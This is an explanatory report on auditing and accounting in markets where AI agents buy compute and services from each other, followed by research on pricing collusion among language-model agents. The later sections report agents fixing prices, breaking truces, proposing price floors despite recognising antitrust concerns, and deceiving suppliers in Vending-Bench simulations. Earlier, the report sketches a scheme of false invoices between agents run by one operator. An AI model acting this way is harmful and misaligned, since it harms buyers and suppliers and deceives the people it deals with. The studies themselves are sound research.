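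An auditor with its own copy of the model can check a seller by re-running a sample of its work. The method of Artola Velasco and colleagues regenerates each reply about seven times. At $4 per million output tokens, doing this for a 500-token summary costs about 1.4 cents, or 3.5 times the original purchase price. If the auditor checks one purchase in 100, the average cost falls to about 0.014 cents per purchase.

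Checking the 32 replies in the earlier example would still cost about 45 cents. The seller's two extra tokens per reply are worth 0.0008 cents, so a buyer would have to make 56,000 more purchases to recover that cost. A shared auditor, or an operator who pools the records of many agents, has a better reason to pay for the test than a single buyer does.

Re-running a question is also a poor way to check hidden reasoning, because the same model can use very different numbers of reasoning tokens each time. An auditor would have to repeat each question many times to learn how many tokens are normal.

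A research agent can pay by result instead of by token, for example at a flat price of 0.4 cents per summary. The seller then gains nothing by inflating its token count, but it still gains by using a cheaper model. The buyer therefore has to judge the quality of the result, which is easy for a sum with a known answer and much harder for a translation of a port tariff.

A flat price also makes the seller pay for any unexpected reasoning. A buyer could send short questions that need a great deal of reasoning, and if the seller raises its price to cover them, customers with easy questions pay too much. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no price based only on the visible output can both be fair to honest buyers and limit the seller's losses when hidden reasoning is inflated. The paper proposes a set of defences that cut the cost of reasoning by 47 per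 cent per call, with an overhead of 2.8 per cent.

| Remedy | What it can show | What it leaves open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested hardware | Which program the machine loaded | Whether that program counts fairly | 1 to 8 per cent of throughput if well configured |
| Cryptographic proof | That the usage and charge follow from the stated computation | Calls that left no record | 1.20 seconds for eight calls, or 8.65 milliseconds if the proof can wait |
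| Re-running a sample | Whether the count is plausible for that text and model | Hidden reasoning, and models the auditor cannot access | About seven regenerations per checked reply |
| Pricing by result | Whether the result is good enough, if the buyer can test it | How much computing the seller used | No token audit for the buyer, but 2.8 per cent overhead for the seller's defences |

Attested hardware currently looks like the most practical way to check a model that its developer keeps secret, because the seller can use it for every request at a modest cost. For open models, re-running a sample of requests is simpler and requires only an itemised bill from the seller.

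### When the buyer is also an agent

An agent can check every bill at almost no cost by multiplying the reported tokens by the published price. This check would have exposed the gateway that overcharged by 62.8 per cent. If the developer has published the rules for splitting text into tokens, the agent can also count the visible tokens itself. The padding test needs 40 calls, which would cost 16 cents at 0.4 cents each. An operator with a thousand agents could run it once and share the result with all of them.

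The research agent will check whether it received the compute it paid for only if its operator has given it a reason to. If the analyst pays whatever the agent spends, the operator saves nothing by finding an overcharge.

The incentive disappears when the same operator runs both agents. Ling and colleagues traced x402 records and found that one operator can control many paying wallets as well as the wallets that receive the money. Suppose the second agent bills for 4,000 reasoning tokens it never used, which adds 1.6 cents to the analyst's costs at $4 per million tokens. The research agent accepts the bill, both agents sign the receipt, and the money stays with their operator, who could use such false invoices to move larger sums out of the agents' economy.

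The two agents' records would match, and neither agent has a reason to give the auditor evidence that contradicts the bill. Even TokenProv's guarantee covers only the evidence the auditor receives. The buyer would not complain, so an audit that depends on a buyer's complaint would never start.

Attested hardware would make this fraud more expensive. The operator could no longer invent 4,000 tokens, because the protected program would not sign for them. The operator would have to run the model and pay for the computing, which could use up most of the 1.6 cents. But neither agent would ask for the attestation, so the analyst, or someone acting for the analyst, would have to require it before the research agent made its first purchase.

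## Keeping books when agents hire other agents

An accurate token count is enough to check one bill, but the supplier may have paid its own suppliers. Suppose the market analyst's research agent, A, pays another company's agent, B, $1.00 for a checked translation of several port tariffs. B pays C, a third company's translation agent, $0.70, and C spends $0.50 on calls to a model provider. The payments total $2.20, but the analyst received one translation that cost $1.00.

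Economists avoid this double counting by adding up value added, which is each seller's income minus what it paid other sellers.

| Seller | Income | Payments to suppliers | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | $1.00 | $0.70 | $0.30 |
| C | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Model provider | $0.50 | Not counted here | $0.50 |
| Total | $2.20 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

The provider also pays for electricity and chips. Including those suppliers would divide the last 50 cents among more companies, but the total would still be $1.00.

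The total of all payments grows with the number of links in the chain. If B's operator inserted another agent that passed the 70 cents on to C unchanged, the total would rise to $2.90 and the translation would be no better. In a long chain where every agent keeps a quarter of its income and passes on the rest, the total approaches four times the original price (1 + 3/4 + 9/16 + … = 4). This inflation differs from wash trading because a real customer is paying for real work.

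An outsider could estimate value added from a blockchain by subtracting what each seller paid other sellers from what it received, without knowing which payments belong to which job. This works only if each seller earns and spends from wallets known to be its own and buys everything on the blockchain, whereas C's operator may well pay the model provider by card. The x402 totals are sums of payments, so they would overstate the size of an economy in which agents hired each other in long chains. The error is probably small today because there is little sign in the records that agents hire each other this way.

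Company accounts can produce another total. Accountants call a seller the "principal" if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and an "agent" if it only arranges for someone else to provide it. (These meanings are unrelated to AI agents and the people they act for.) If B checks C's work and is responsible for the result, its operator reports $1.00 of revenue and $0.70 of costs. If B only passes the job to C for a fee, its operator reports $0.30 of revenue. The three sellers' total revenue is then $1.50 instead of $2.20.

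Large AI companies already differ on this point. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reports that when a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only the share it keeps from certain sales through partners. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts. Switching methods would reportedly lower Anthropic's revenue figure by 6 to 10 per cent. The effect is much larger in a chain where most of the money goes to suppliers, as with B, whose revenue changes by 70 per cent.

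### What the analyst can see

The $1.00 purchase leaves traces in several sets of records, and the analyst has ready access to few of them.

| Ledger | What it contains about the job | What the analyst can see |
|---|---|---|
| A's wallet and log | B's quote and the $1.00 payment | Everything, if A's operator shares the log |
| B's books | $1.00 of income and $0.70 paid to C | Whatever B's operator has agreed to disclose |
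| C's books | $0.70 of income and $0.50 of model use | Nothing, without C's cooperation |
| Model provider's usage records | Tokens charged to C's account | Nothing, without C's or the provider's cooperation |
| Public blockchain, if every payment settles there | Three transfers, with addresses, amounts and times | All three transfers, but not that they belong to one job |

The last row is less informative than it looks, because B's 70-cent payment to C can be hard to match to a particular job. If B serves a hundred customers in the same minute, the payment could relate to any of them. B may also pay C once a day for everything, in which case no single transfer matches the job. The model provider can see what C asked the model to do, but not whose report the work was for.

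### How companies book prepaid credits

C probably does not pay the provider when it makes its model calls. If its operator bought $100 of credits in March and the job runs in May, a list of payments shows $100 in March and nothing in May, although the cost of the job arose in May.

Most such sales fall under IFRS 15, which companies use in much of the world, or its American counterpart, ASC 606. Under both, the provider records the $100 in March as a contract liability, not revenue, because it owes the customer $100 worth of service. When C uses 50 cents of credit, the provider moves 50 cents from the liability to revenue, and C's operator moves 50 cents from its $100 prepaid asset to expenses.

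Customers leave some of the credits they buy unused, and accountants call the unused part breakage. A provider with enough experience to predict breakage records it as revenue gradually, in proportion to the credits customers use. Suppose it expects customers to leave $10 of every $100 unused. Once a customer has used $45, which is half of the expected $90, the provider records that $45 plus half of the $10, or $50. A provider that cannot predict breakage has to wait to record any until the chance of further use is remote, for instance because the credits have expired. Any unused balance that the law requires the provider to hand to the state remains a liability.

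The timing of when revenue is recorded matters for the largest vendors. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives its remaining performance obligations, which are revenue from existing customer arrangements that it has yet to record. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), customers' usage affects when the company can record that revenue.

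If credits were transferable, a customer that no longer needs its last $10 of credits could pass them to an agent that does, so past breakage would not reliably predict future breakage. In the example above, the provider has recorded $5 more revenue than the value of the service it has delivered, and would have to correct its books if customers began using all their credits.

When an agent earns credits, its operator has to work out what they are worth. Accounting standards require a company to measure payment in kind at fair value, which is easy if the credits are denominated in dollars and the operator would have bought them anyway. It is harder for a claim on ten million tokens of a particular model, which may have no market price and could lose value when the vendor releases a better model.

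The liability may also change if other sellers accept the credits and the vendor pays them in cash. The credits would then resemble a prepaid card that works in many shops. In 2016, the committee that interprets the international standards concluded that the issuer of such a card has a financial liability, because it must pay the shops. The gradual treatment of breakage under IFRS 15 does not apply to financial liabilities. American rules, which changed the same year, still allow it for many prepaid cards. Neither standard mentions compute credits, so a vendor and its auditors would have to work out which of these arrangements its terms most resemble.

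Outsiders can roughly estimate how much service a listed vendor owes from its contract liabilities. But that figure is in dollars and usually includes subscriptions and other advance payments, so they can't tell from it how many tokens the vendor has promised.

### A usage record that names the agent

Vendors normally charge model use to an account or an API key. If forty agents share one key, the bill shows only their combined use. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *InterSAGE* attributing each use to a particular agent and the agents that gave it the work.

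Their design gives every agent an identity card, a signed credential that ties it to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A central registry endorses the cards. The agent's signing key stays in a protected component that they call the kernel, so a hijacked language model cannot read the key or rewrite old records. Whenever the agent uses a model, the system creates a record with these fields:

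| Field | Content | Use in the books |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Permanent identifier of the agent that used the tokens | Separates agents that share an account |
| Session ID | The session that two agents opened after checking each other's cards | Links the use to the terms they agreed |
| Provider | The company that ran the model | Identifies whose bill to compare |
| Model | Name and version | Identifies the right price |
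| Input tokens | Tokens the model read | Priced separately from output |
| Output tokens | Tokens the model wrote | Usually the more expensive part |
| Timestamp | Time of use | Assigns the cost to a period |
| Delegation chain | Identity cards in order, from the first agent to the one that used the tokens | Shows for whom the agent was working |
| Signature | The agent's signature over the record | Reveals later changes |

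The record has no field for the price. An agent can advertise its rates in its registry entry and agree on terms when it opens a session. An accountant therefore has to combine the record with those terms or with the provider's price list. The signature does not show whether the token count is accurate.

Suppose A, B and C all belong to one company, and A created B, which created C. To find out who should bear the cost of C's model calls, an auditor would:

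1. check the signature on C's usage record against the public key on C's card;
2. follow the delegation chain from C's card to B's and then A's, checking that each parent signed its child's card;
3. confirm that A's card leads back to the central registry;
4. read the operator's identity from A's card and charge the cost there.

The chain also limits what the agents can do. A child's card cannot grant more permissions than its parent's or stay valid longer, and cancelling A's card also cancels B's and C's.

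Zou and colleagues prevent delegation between different organisations' accounts, so that nobody can use a chain to pass permissions to an outsider. This also makes spending harder to trace. In the original example, three companies run the three agents. A cannot issue a card to B, so the two check each other's cards as strangers and open a session. The chain in C's usage record would then end at C's own operator. To connect C's tokens to the analyst's $1.00, somebody would have to match session numbers across all three companies' records.

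The design therefore seems best suited to dividing costs inside a company, which may also be where firms need it soonest. Gong regards an internal marketplace as a near-term use of payments between agents. A firm would approve a set of agents for work such as data, pricing and compliance, give each a human owner and a budget, and record their purchases in its own ledger to settle them. It could then charge expensive model calls to the desk that caused them.

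### The reason for a payment

Even a complete usage record leaves out why A wanted the translation and whether it had permission to spend $1.00 on it. Gong proposes an "evidence envelope", a single structured file for each payment, which would hold:

- the mandate and the budget limit;
- the supplier's identity and the version of the spending policy in force;
- the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt;
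- the reconciliation, which matches the payment to the bill;
- the outcome of any referral to a human.

Gong's example is an agent that monitors financial risk. When it detects that some collateral has become volatile, it requests a price feed from an approved data agent. It checks the seller against a list and the fee against its spending cap, pays in stablecoins, and attaches the signed delivery receipt to its risk report. An auditor can later trace the purchase from the event that prompted it to the decision it influenced.

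The envelope is useful only if the firm also knows about the agent. Gong's "Know Your Agent" checks cover who stands behind the agent, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, why and how it took a particular action, and who can stop or reverse that action. An agent that is technically able to sign a payment may still lack permission to make it, so the firm needs evidence of both on file.

The two proposals complement each other fairly well. InterSAGE's record would show which model C used and how many tokens, and the envelope would show that A had authority to buy a translation. But the envelope binds one buyer to one supplier, and Gong's list does not include the supplier's own purchases. B and C would each need an envelope for their part of the chain.

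Neither proposal has been tested in practice. Zou and colleagues describe theirs as a positioning paper and leave performance measurements, formal proofs and simulated attacks to later work. They specify identity and delegation in detail but only outline token tracing and payments. Gong's proposal is a conceptual chapter, and Gong notes that no common format for such evidence exists yet. More limited tools already work: x402 confirms payments, some wallets enforce spending limits, and agents can register on public blockchains. TokenProv, the billing system that matches signed receipts to accepted calls, has at least run in timed experiments.

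### What a blockchain record proves

If agent A pays agent B $1.00 in stablecoins on a public blockchain, the record proves that someone with A's key signed the transfer and that the money moved to B's address. The record is extremely difficult to change afterwards, so it is better evidence of payment than a log on the operator's own server.

The record does not show who controls either key. An employee, a thief or the operator of both wallets could have produced the same signature. The record also omits the reason for the payment and what B delivered. A program on a blockchain cannot supply this information because, as Gong points out, it cannot determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent or whether the data the agent bought was useful.

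Public registries are meant to help identify who is behind an address. The most prominent standard, ERC-8004, came into use on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It gives each agent a numbered identity that points to a file describing the agent and its services. Owners can name a separate wallet to receive payments, but only with a signature from that wallet. The registry can therefore show that A's payment went to an address belonging to the registered agent B.

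It cannot show which company runs B. Registration is voluntary, and the owner writes the description. Any links to the agent's identities on other blockchains are also unverified. The owner can transfer the identity to someone else, which clears the payment wallet but leaves the old ratings in place. An auditor would therefore have to check who held the identity on the day of the payment.

Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities on 26 networks on 3 August 2026. BNB Smart Chain had 62 per cent of the identities but only 2 per cent of the customer feedback on agents. Base had about 10 per cent of the identities and 79 per cent of the feedback. Base had ten feedback entries per identity, while BNB Smart Chain had one for every twenty identities.

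Most identities do not lead to a usable service. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 173,473 registrations made by 13 May on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. A valid file listing at least one service existed for 3 per cent of identities on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base. More than half of the identities on Ethereum pointed to no file at all. Ownership on Ethereum was also concentrated, with 1 per cent of wallets holding 58.5 per cent of identities. This need not be suspicious, since platforms may register agents for their users. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed on 6,909 of them to different addresses.

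The totals are uncertain. Xiong and colleagues found about 51,000 identities on Base in May, but Jin and colleagues found about 41,000 in August. The two teams used different data sources, and a real fall of that size seems unlikely.

The feedback would not help an auditor judge whether B was a sensible choice of supplier. Posting an entry typically cost between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the network, and reviewers did not have to prove they had bought anything. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers on the three networks as seemingly coordinated accounts. The rating field also accepts almost any number, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut the most-reviewed agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it had 1,552 ratings. On Base, the field contained revenue figures instead of scores in 730 entries.

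A separate ERC-8004 registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. These checks would be more useful evidence of delivery, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of the registry on the three networks.

### Who gets to read the books

The analyst could answer more questions with fuller records, but B has a commercial reason to withhold them. Part of B's margin is payment for knowing a good supplier, and if the analyst learns that C does the translation for 70 cents, A can hire C directly next time.

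Records can also expose people who have no part in the transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete audit trail may contain health records, privileged legal material or financial details. Showing it to an auditor could break the rules the audit is meant to check. Yet there are also legal duties to keep records, and the paper points out that neither these duties nor data-protection law specify how much of a delegation chain must be kept.

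Some of this information already reaches outsiders. According to *Hardening x402* (2026), every x402 payment request carries the web address of the purchase, a description and a reason, and both the seller's server and the facilitator receive them as readable text. A law firm's agent could reveal a client's name by buying a document whose address contains it. The paper proposes filtering out personal information before the agent pays. The firm would then need to keep a private copy of the unfiltered request, or its own auditors would not know the reason for the purchase.

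Another approach is to make payments harder to connect. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol in which an agent uses a new address for every transaction. The software derives each address from the human owner's secret and details such as the agent's ID and the transaction number. Someone with that secret and the agent's records should be able to work out which addresses belong to the agent, while outsiders see what appear to be unrelated wallets. The protection weakens when the owner gathers the money in one place, so the software combines transfers in batches and varies their order and timing. Wang has released the code with 208 software tests, and sets out targets for security and speed and a method for testing them. If such addresses were widely used, researchers would find it much harder to identify wallets controlled by the same party.

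Some designs keep records closed to the public but let an auditor open selected parts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) works as follows:

1. The recorder encrypts each event under its own key and stores it privately.
2. It adds a hash of the event to a permanent log.
3. An auditor who wants to examine three events out of a thousand receives only those three keys.
4. The auditor decrypts the events and checks each one against its hash.

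The software derives a key for each period from a master secret, and a key for each event from that period's key. Nobody can use one event's key to read other events. But a court that obtains a period's key can read every event in that period, so undisclosed events stay private only while the audit is cooperative.

An auditor using this system can choose events at random from the log, and the company cannot swap an awkward record for a harmless one. The auditor would still miss a payment that the company never recorded, but comparing the log with wallet transfers or a supplier's records could reveal it.

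In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI agent running in protected hardware examines the records and answers questions about them, so the person checking never sees them. The analyst might ask whether B's supplier is on a list of barred companies and receive a signed answer without learning the supplier's name. The detailed report, which includes the AI's reasoning, is encrypted so that only the audited company can open it, for example to defend itself in court. Even if the hardware works as intended, the AI may misread the records.

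*Protocol-Embedded Compliance for Privacy-Preserving, Non-Custodial Digital Payments* (2026) proposes giving an authorised auditor certificates showing that payments met set rules, instead of access to the payments. This works for checking a fixed requirement, such as screening a supplier before paying it. It is less useful for finding unexpected patterns, because the auditor cannot search the payments for something that no rule covers.

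All these designs become harder to use when the chain crosses company boundaries. A's keys do not open B's or C's records, and each company may follow different rules about what it can reveal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* makes a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it. They work well for a single credential, but a chain has several issuers and narrows the permissions at each step. Some permissions also depend on the meaning of words, such as "buy only what the report needs", which nobody can reduce to a number for a proof to check.

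## How agents come to charge each other more than competitive prices

Complete payment records would show the analyst what each agent in a chain paid, but not whether competition had set the price. Suppose three companies' agents sell document summaries, and all raise their price from 0.4 to 0.6 cents on the same morning. If their costs haven't changed, they may have agreed on the new price, or each may have learned not to undercut the others. They may also have chosen 0.6 cents independently because they run on the same model.

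Agents must send each other messages to agree explicitly on prices. In a simulated auction from *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a selling agent wrote to the others: "Suggest minimum of 25 USD to maximize profits. Agree?"

In tacit collusion, sellers keep their prices high without exchanging messages, because each expects the others to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices.

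Agents that share a model can charge the same price without reacting to each other. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran simulated markets in which agents could charge anything from 0 to 5. Agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened at 3.00 in all 220 cases, before seeing any other seller's price.

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) applies the term to any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without a human designing them to. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reserves it for cases where sellers would punish a price cut. The difference matters because high prices that nobody enforces may last only until one seller tries a lower price.

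### The collusion index

Most of the experiments measure collusion by comparing the sellers' profit with two benchmarks. Competitive profit is what a seller earns when no seller could gain by changing its own price alone. Monopoly profit is what it would earn if a single owner set everyone's prices to maximise the total. The collusion index is:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

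Suppose each agent selling summaries would earn $10 a day under competition and $18 if a single owner controlled them all. If each earns $16, Δ = (16 − 10) / (18 − 10) = 0.75, so the agents make three-quarters of the extra profit a monopolist would make.

The index can be low even when prices are high. If the agents charge so much that most buyers leave, and each agent earns only $9, Δ is −0.125, the same as if a price war had cut each agent's profit to $9.

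Sellers find it hard to keep prices high because each can gain by cutting its own price. In Lee's market of four sellers, each unit costs 1.00 to supply, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. When all four charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each. If the others then charge the competitive price permanently, and every seller earns 0.08 per period as a result, the seller that cut its price gains 0.14 once and loses 0.12 in every later period.

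Whether that is worthwhile depends on the seller's discount factor, which is how much it values a unit of profit next period compared with one today. The cut does not pay if the discount factor is at least:

(profit from cutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from cutting − competitive profit) = (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08) ≈ 0.54

A seller that values next period's profit at 90 per cent of today's would keep its price high, and one that values it at 40 per cent would cut its price.

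### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs could learn by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation. After long training, pairs of these programs set high prices, punished each other's price cuts, and then returned to the high prices. Critics doubted that companies would use such programs, because training took a long time and competitors could easily exploit them.

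A language model doesn't need such training. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profit. They could not send messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the competitor was also a program.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both set the goal of maximising long-run profit, and both led to prices above the competitive level. One version included a note that a lower price usually sells more. The other repeated the profit goal instead, and it produced higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. An operator could therefore push prices up with wording that looks harmless.

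To find out why, the researchers restarted runs from an early period and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then charged substantially more. The researchers report in a later version of the paper that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

Agents can also avoid competition by dividing up the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave pairs of agents two goods to produce. According to Lee's summary, each agent withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply, again without exchanging messages. If one agent selling summaries stopped accepting Portuguese documents and another stopped accepting Spanish ones, each could raise its price without any sign of matching prices.

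### What agents do when they can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated metals market with five buying and five selling agents. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the trade price halfway between them. The researchers ran ten sessions in which sellers could message one another and ten in which they could not.

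With messages, sellers' asking prices rose and became more alike. The average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. But the sellers' total profit was lower, at about $451 compared with $613, so they must have made fewer sales. Profits varied so much between sessions that this difference may be due to chance.

Pressure from management had a larger effect on prices. When the "CEO" sent a message threatening to decommission agents that failed to keep healthy profit margins, the average trade price rose to $96.26, but total profit did not rise.

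Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between the two valuations. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that messages change how sellers behave than that messages raise prices above a competitive level.

Agents have more freedom in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Each agent runs a vending machine at the same location and tries to make as much money as it can. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

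Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the newer Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

Agreements in the Arena often broke down. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. All three were buying drinks at $1.50. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account that Sol persuaded the others to sell for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller.

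TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Opus 5 had recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed price floors.

In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding, though all three deceived their suppliers (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Four games are too few to show that these models never collude. The Arena reports show no steady trend from one release to the next, so an operator who updates an agent's model cannot assume that the new model will treat competitors as the old one did.

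### More sellers, and sellers that differ

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested which differences between sellers make tacit collusion harder. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were told to maximise profit over a long period, and "short-sighted" ones over a short period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
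| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A short-sighted agent gives less weight to the profits it would later lose in a price war, so it is more likely to cut its price. An agent that cannot see its competitor's past prices cannot reliably tell when the competitor has undercut it, so it cannot credibly threaten to respond.

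Pairing a large model with a small one made almost no difference. The larger model set a high price first, and the smaller one followed.

The jump to 36 per cent with three sellers is surprising, though the competitive price usually falls as sellers join a market, which leaves more room for prices above it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found a clearer decline from two sellers to three. The index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. Most of the smaller open models they tested earned less than the competitive profit with either number of sellers.

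Lee asked whether using models from different vendors would protect buyers. Four sellers used the cheapest models from four vendors in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. The table shows six of the combinations. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

| Models used by the four sellers | Average Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 only | 0.79 | 1.91 |
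| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek Flash only | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 nano only | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower the index. It averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding Gemini tended to raise the index, because Gemini's prices started and settled highest. But Gemini earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek competitors, which charged a few cents less and won more customers. So the seller that profits most from a high price may not be the one that raised it.

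Some of the high prices were mistakes. GPT-5 nano's prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. In four runs, all the Gemini agents kept their opening price of 3.00 and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half the competitive profit.

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, but the setting matters too. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 with four sellers in Lee's experiment and only 0.19 with three in Lee and Park's, although in theory collusion should be harder with more sellers. The two experiments used different instructions. Lee's agents also saw 20 periods of prices, while Lee and Park's saw one, and Lee counted only the last 50 periods of each run, while Lee and Park averaged over all periods. A score from either experiment is therefore a poor predictor of how the same model would price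 document summaries.

### Whether anyone would punish a cut

A high price looks the same in the records whether or not the sellers would punish someone who undercut it. Tran and Yu test for such punishment by copying a simulated market while it is running. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, then compare how its competitor behaves in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so the cut should be the main reason for any difference.

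Even a seller that cares only about today's profit would match roughly 30 to 45 per cent of a competitor's price cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the competitor.

They used this test to study what reinforcement learning teaches a small language model. In this kind of training, choices that earned more profit become more likely. The results depended on the model's training partner:

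- Against copies of itself, the model learned a fixed mark-up close to the competitive one and ignored what the other seller charged.
- Against a program that repeated the model's last price, it learned to keep its price high, because any cut came back to it. It did not learn to punish cuts.
- Against a program that often undercut it, it learned to match each cut.

Tran and Yu then paired trained models with their own copies. In most runs, models trained against either the repeating program or the undercutting one charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Copies trained against the repeating program did not respond to a 10 per cent price cut, so the seller that made the cut profited, but copies trained against the undercutting program could match the cut and make it unprofitable.

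Even this enforcement was weak. It worked in only four of nine training runs, and price cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. In two of the other runs, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below. The model never learned to respond to a price cut with a price war, which would have deterred the undercutting program. It tried this only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities per run, too rarely to learn that it would be profitable.

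Of nine models that set prices from instructions alone, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also question part of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price, as it would if agents were punishing price cuts. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent told to consider only the current period, which had no reason to punish. The experiment with replaced plans still suggests that fear of a price war raises prices, but it does not show that any agent would actually punish a price cut.

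Many of the high prices instead came from simple rules tied to the numbers in the instructions. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, the price index changed in six of seven tests on open models, although the new unit made no economic difference. If agents that sell compute behave the same way, a seller might settle on a different real price when it quotes 4,000 tokens than when it quotes 0.4 cents.

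### How far the results apply to markets in compute

These markets favour collusion because agents buy small services repeatedly and software can change a price within seconds. Other sellers could therefore match a price cut before the first seller gained much from it.

Sellers can also easily see each other's prices. An x402 server sends its quote before anyone pays, so a seller can check a competitor's price by requesting the service without buying it. This removes the gap in price data that reduced the price increase to 7 per cent in Keppo and colleagues' experiment.

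Many sellers may also depend on the same few model suppliers. In Tran and Yu's experiment, enforcement could emerge when copies of one model met, even though nobody had trained them to collude. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a vendor sells agents that keep prices high. Each customer would earn more by using them, without needing to contact the others. But shared suppliers can also make prices rise together without collusion, because a model provider that charges more per token raises costs for every seller that uses the model.

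Free entry works against collusion. Anyone with access to a model can offer summaries, and the buyer can do the work itself. At the rates in the earlier example, summarising the port tariff costs 0.4 cents in model use, so a research agent with access to a suitable model has little reason to pay 0.6 cents for the summary.

Sellers are also more tempted to undercut each other when buyers can switch easily, and an x402 buyer needs no account with a new seller. The temptation is weaker if buying agents choose badly. In Magentic Marketplace, buying agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a seller that was cheaper but slower to respond might win few customers.

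A seller can also break a price agreement without changing its listed price, by using a better model or offering a private discount. Other sellers would have trouble noticing this. In most of the pricing experiments, by contrast, the agents sold fixed products at prices everyone could see.

Collusion seems harder to sustain among agents that resell simple services than among companies that run models, because entering the market for running models costs far more. A proprietary model with only one supplier could have a high price without any collusion.

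### Why simulations may overstate the risk

Sceptics can point out that a simulated duopoly leaves out much of what breaks up real cartels. Typically, the same two sellers face a fixed demand formula for hundreds of periods, their costs stay the same, and no competitor enters. Keppo and colleagues' finding that prices rose by only 3 per cent with five sellers supports this objection, as do Tran and Yu's findings that few models punish price cuts.

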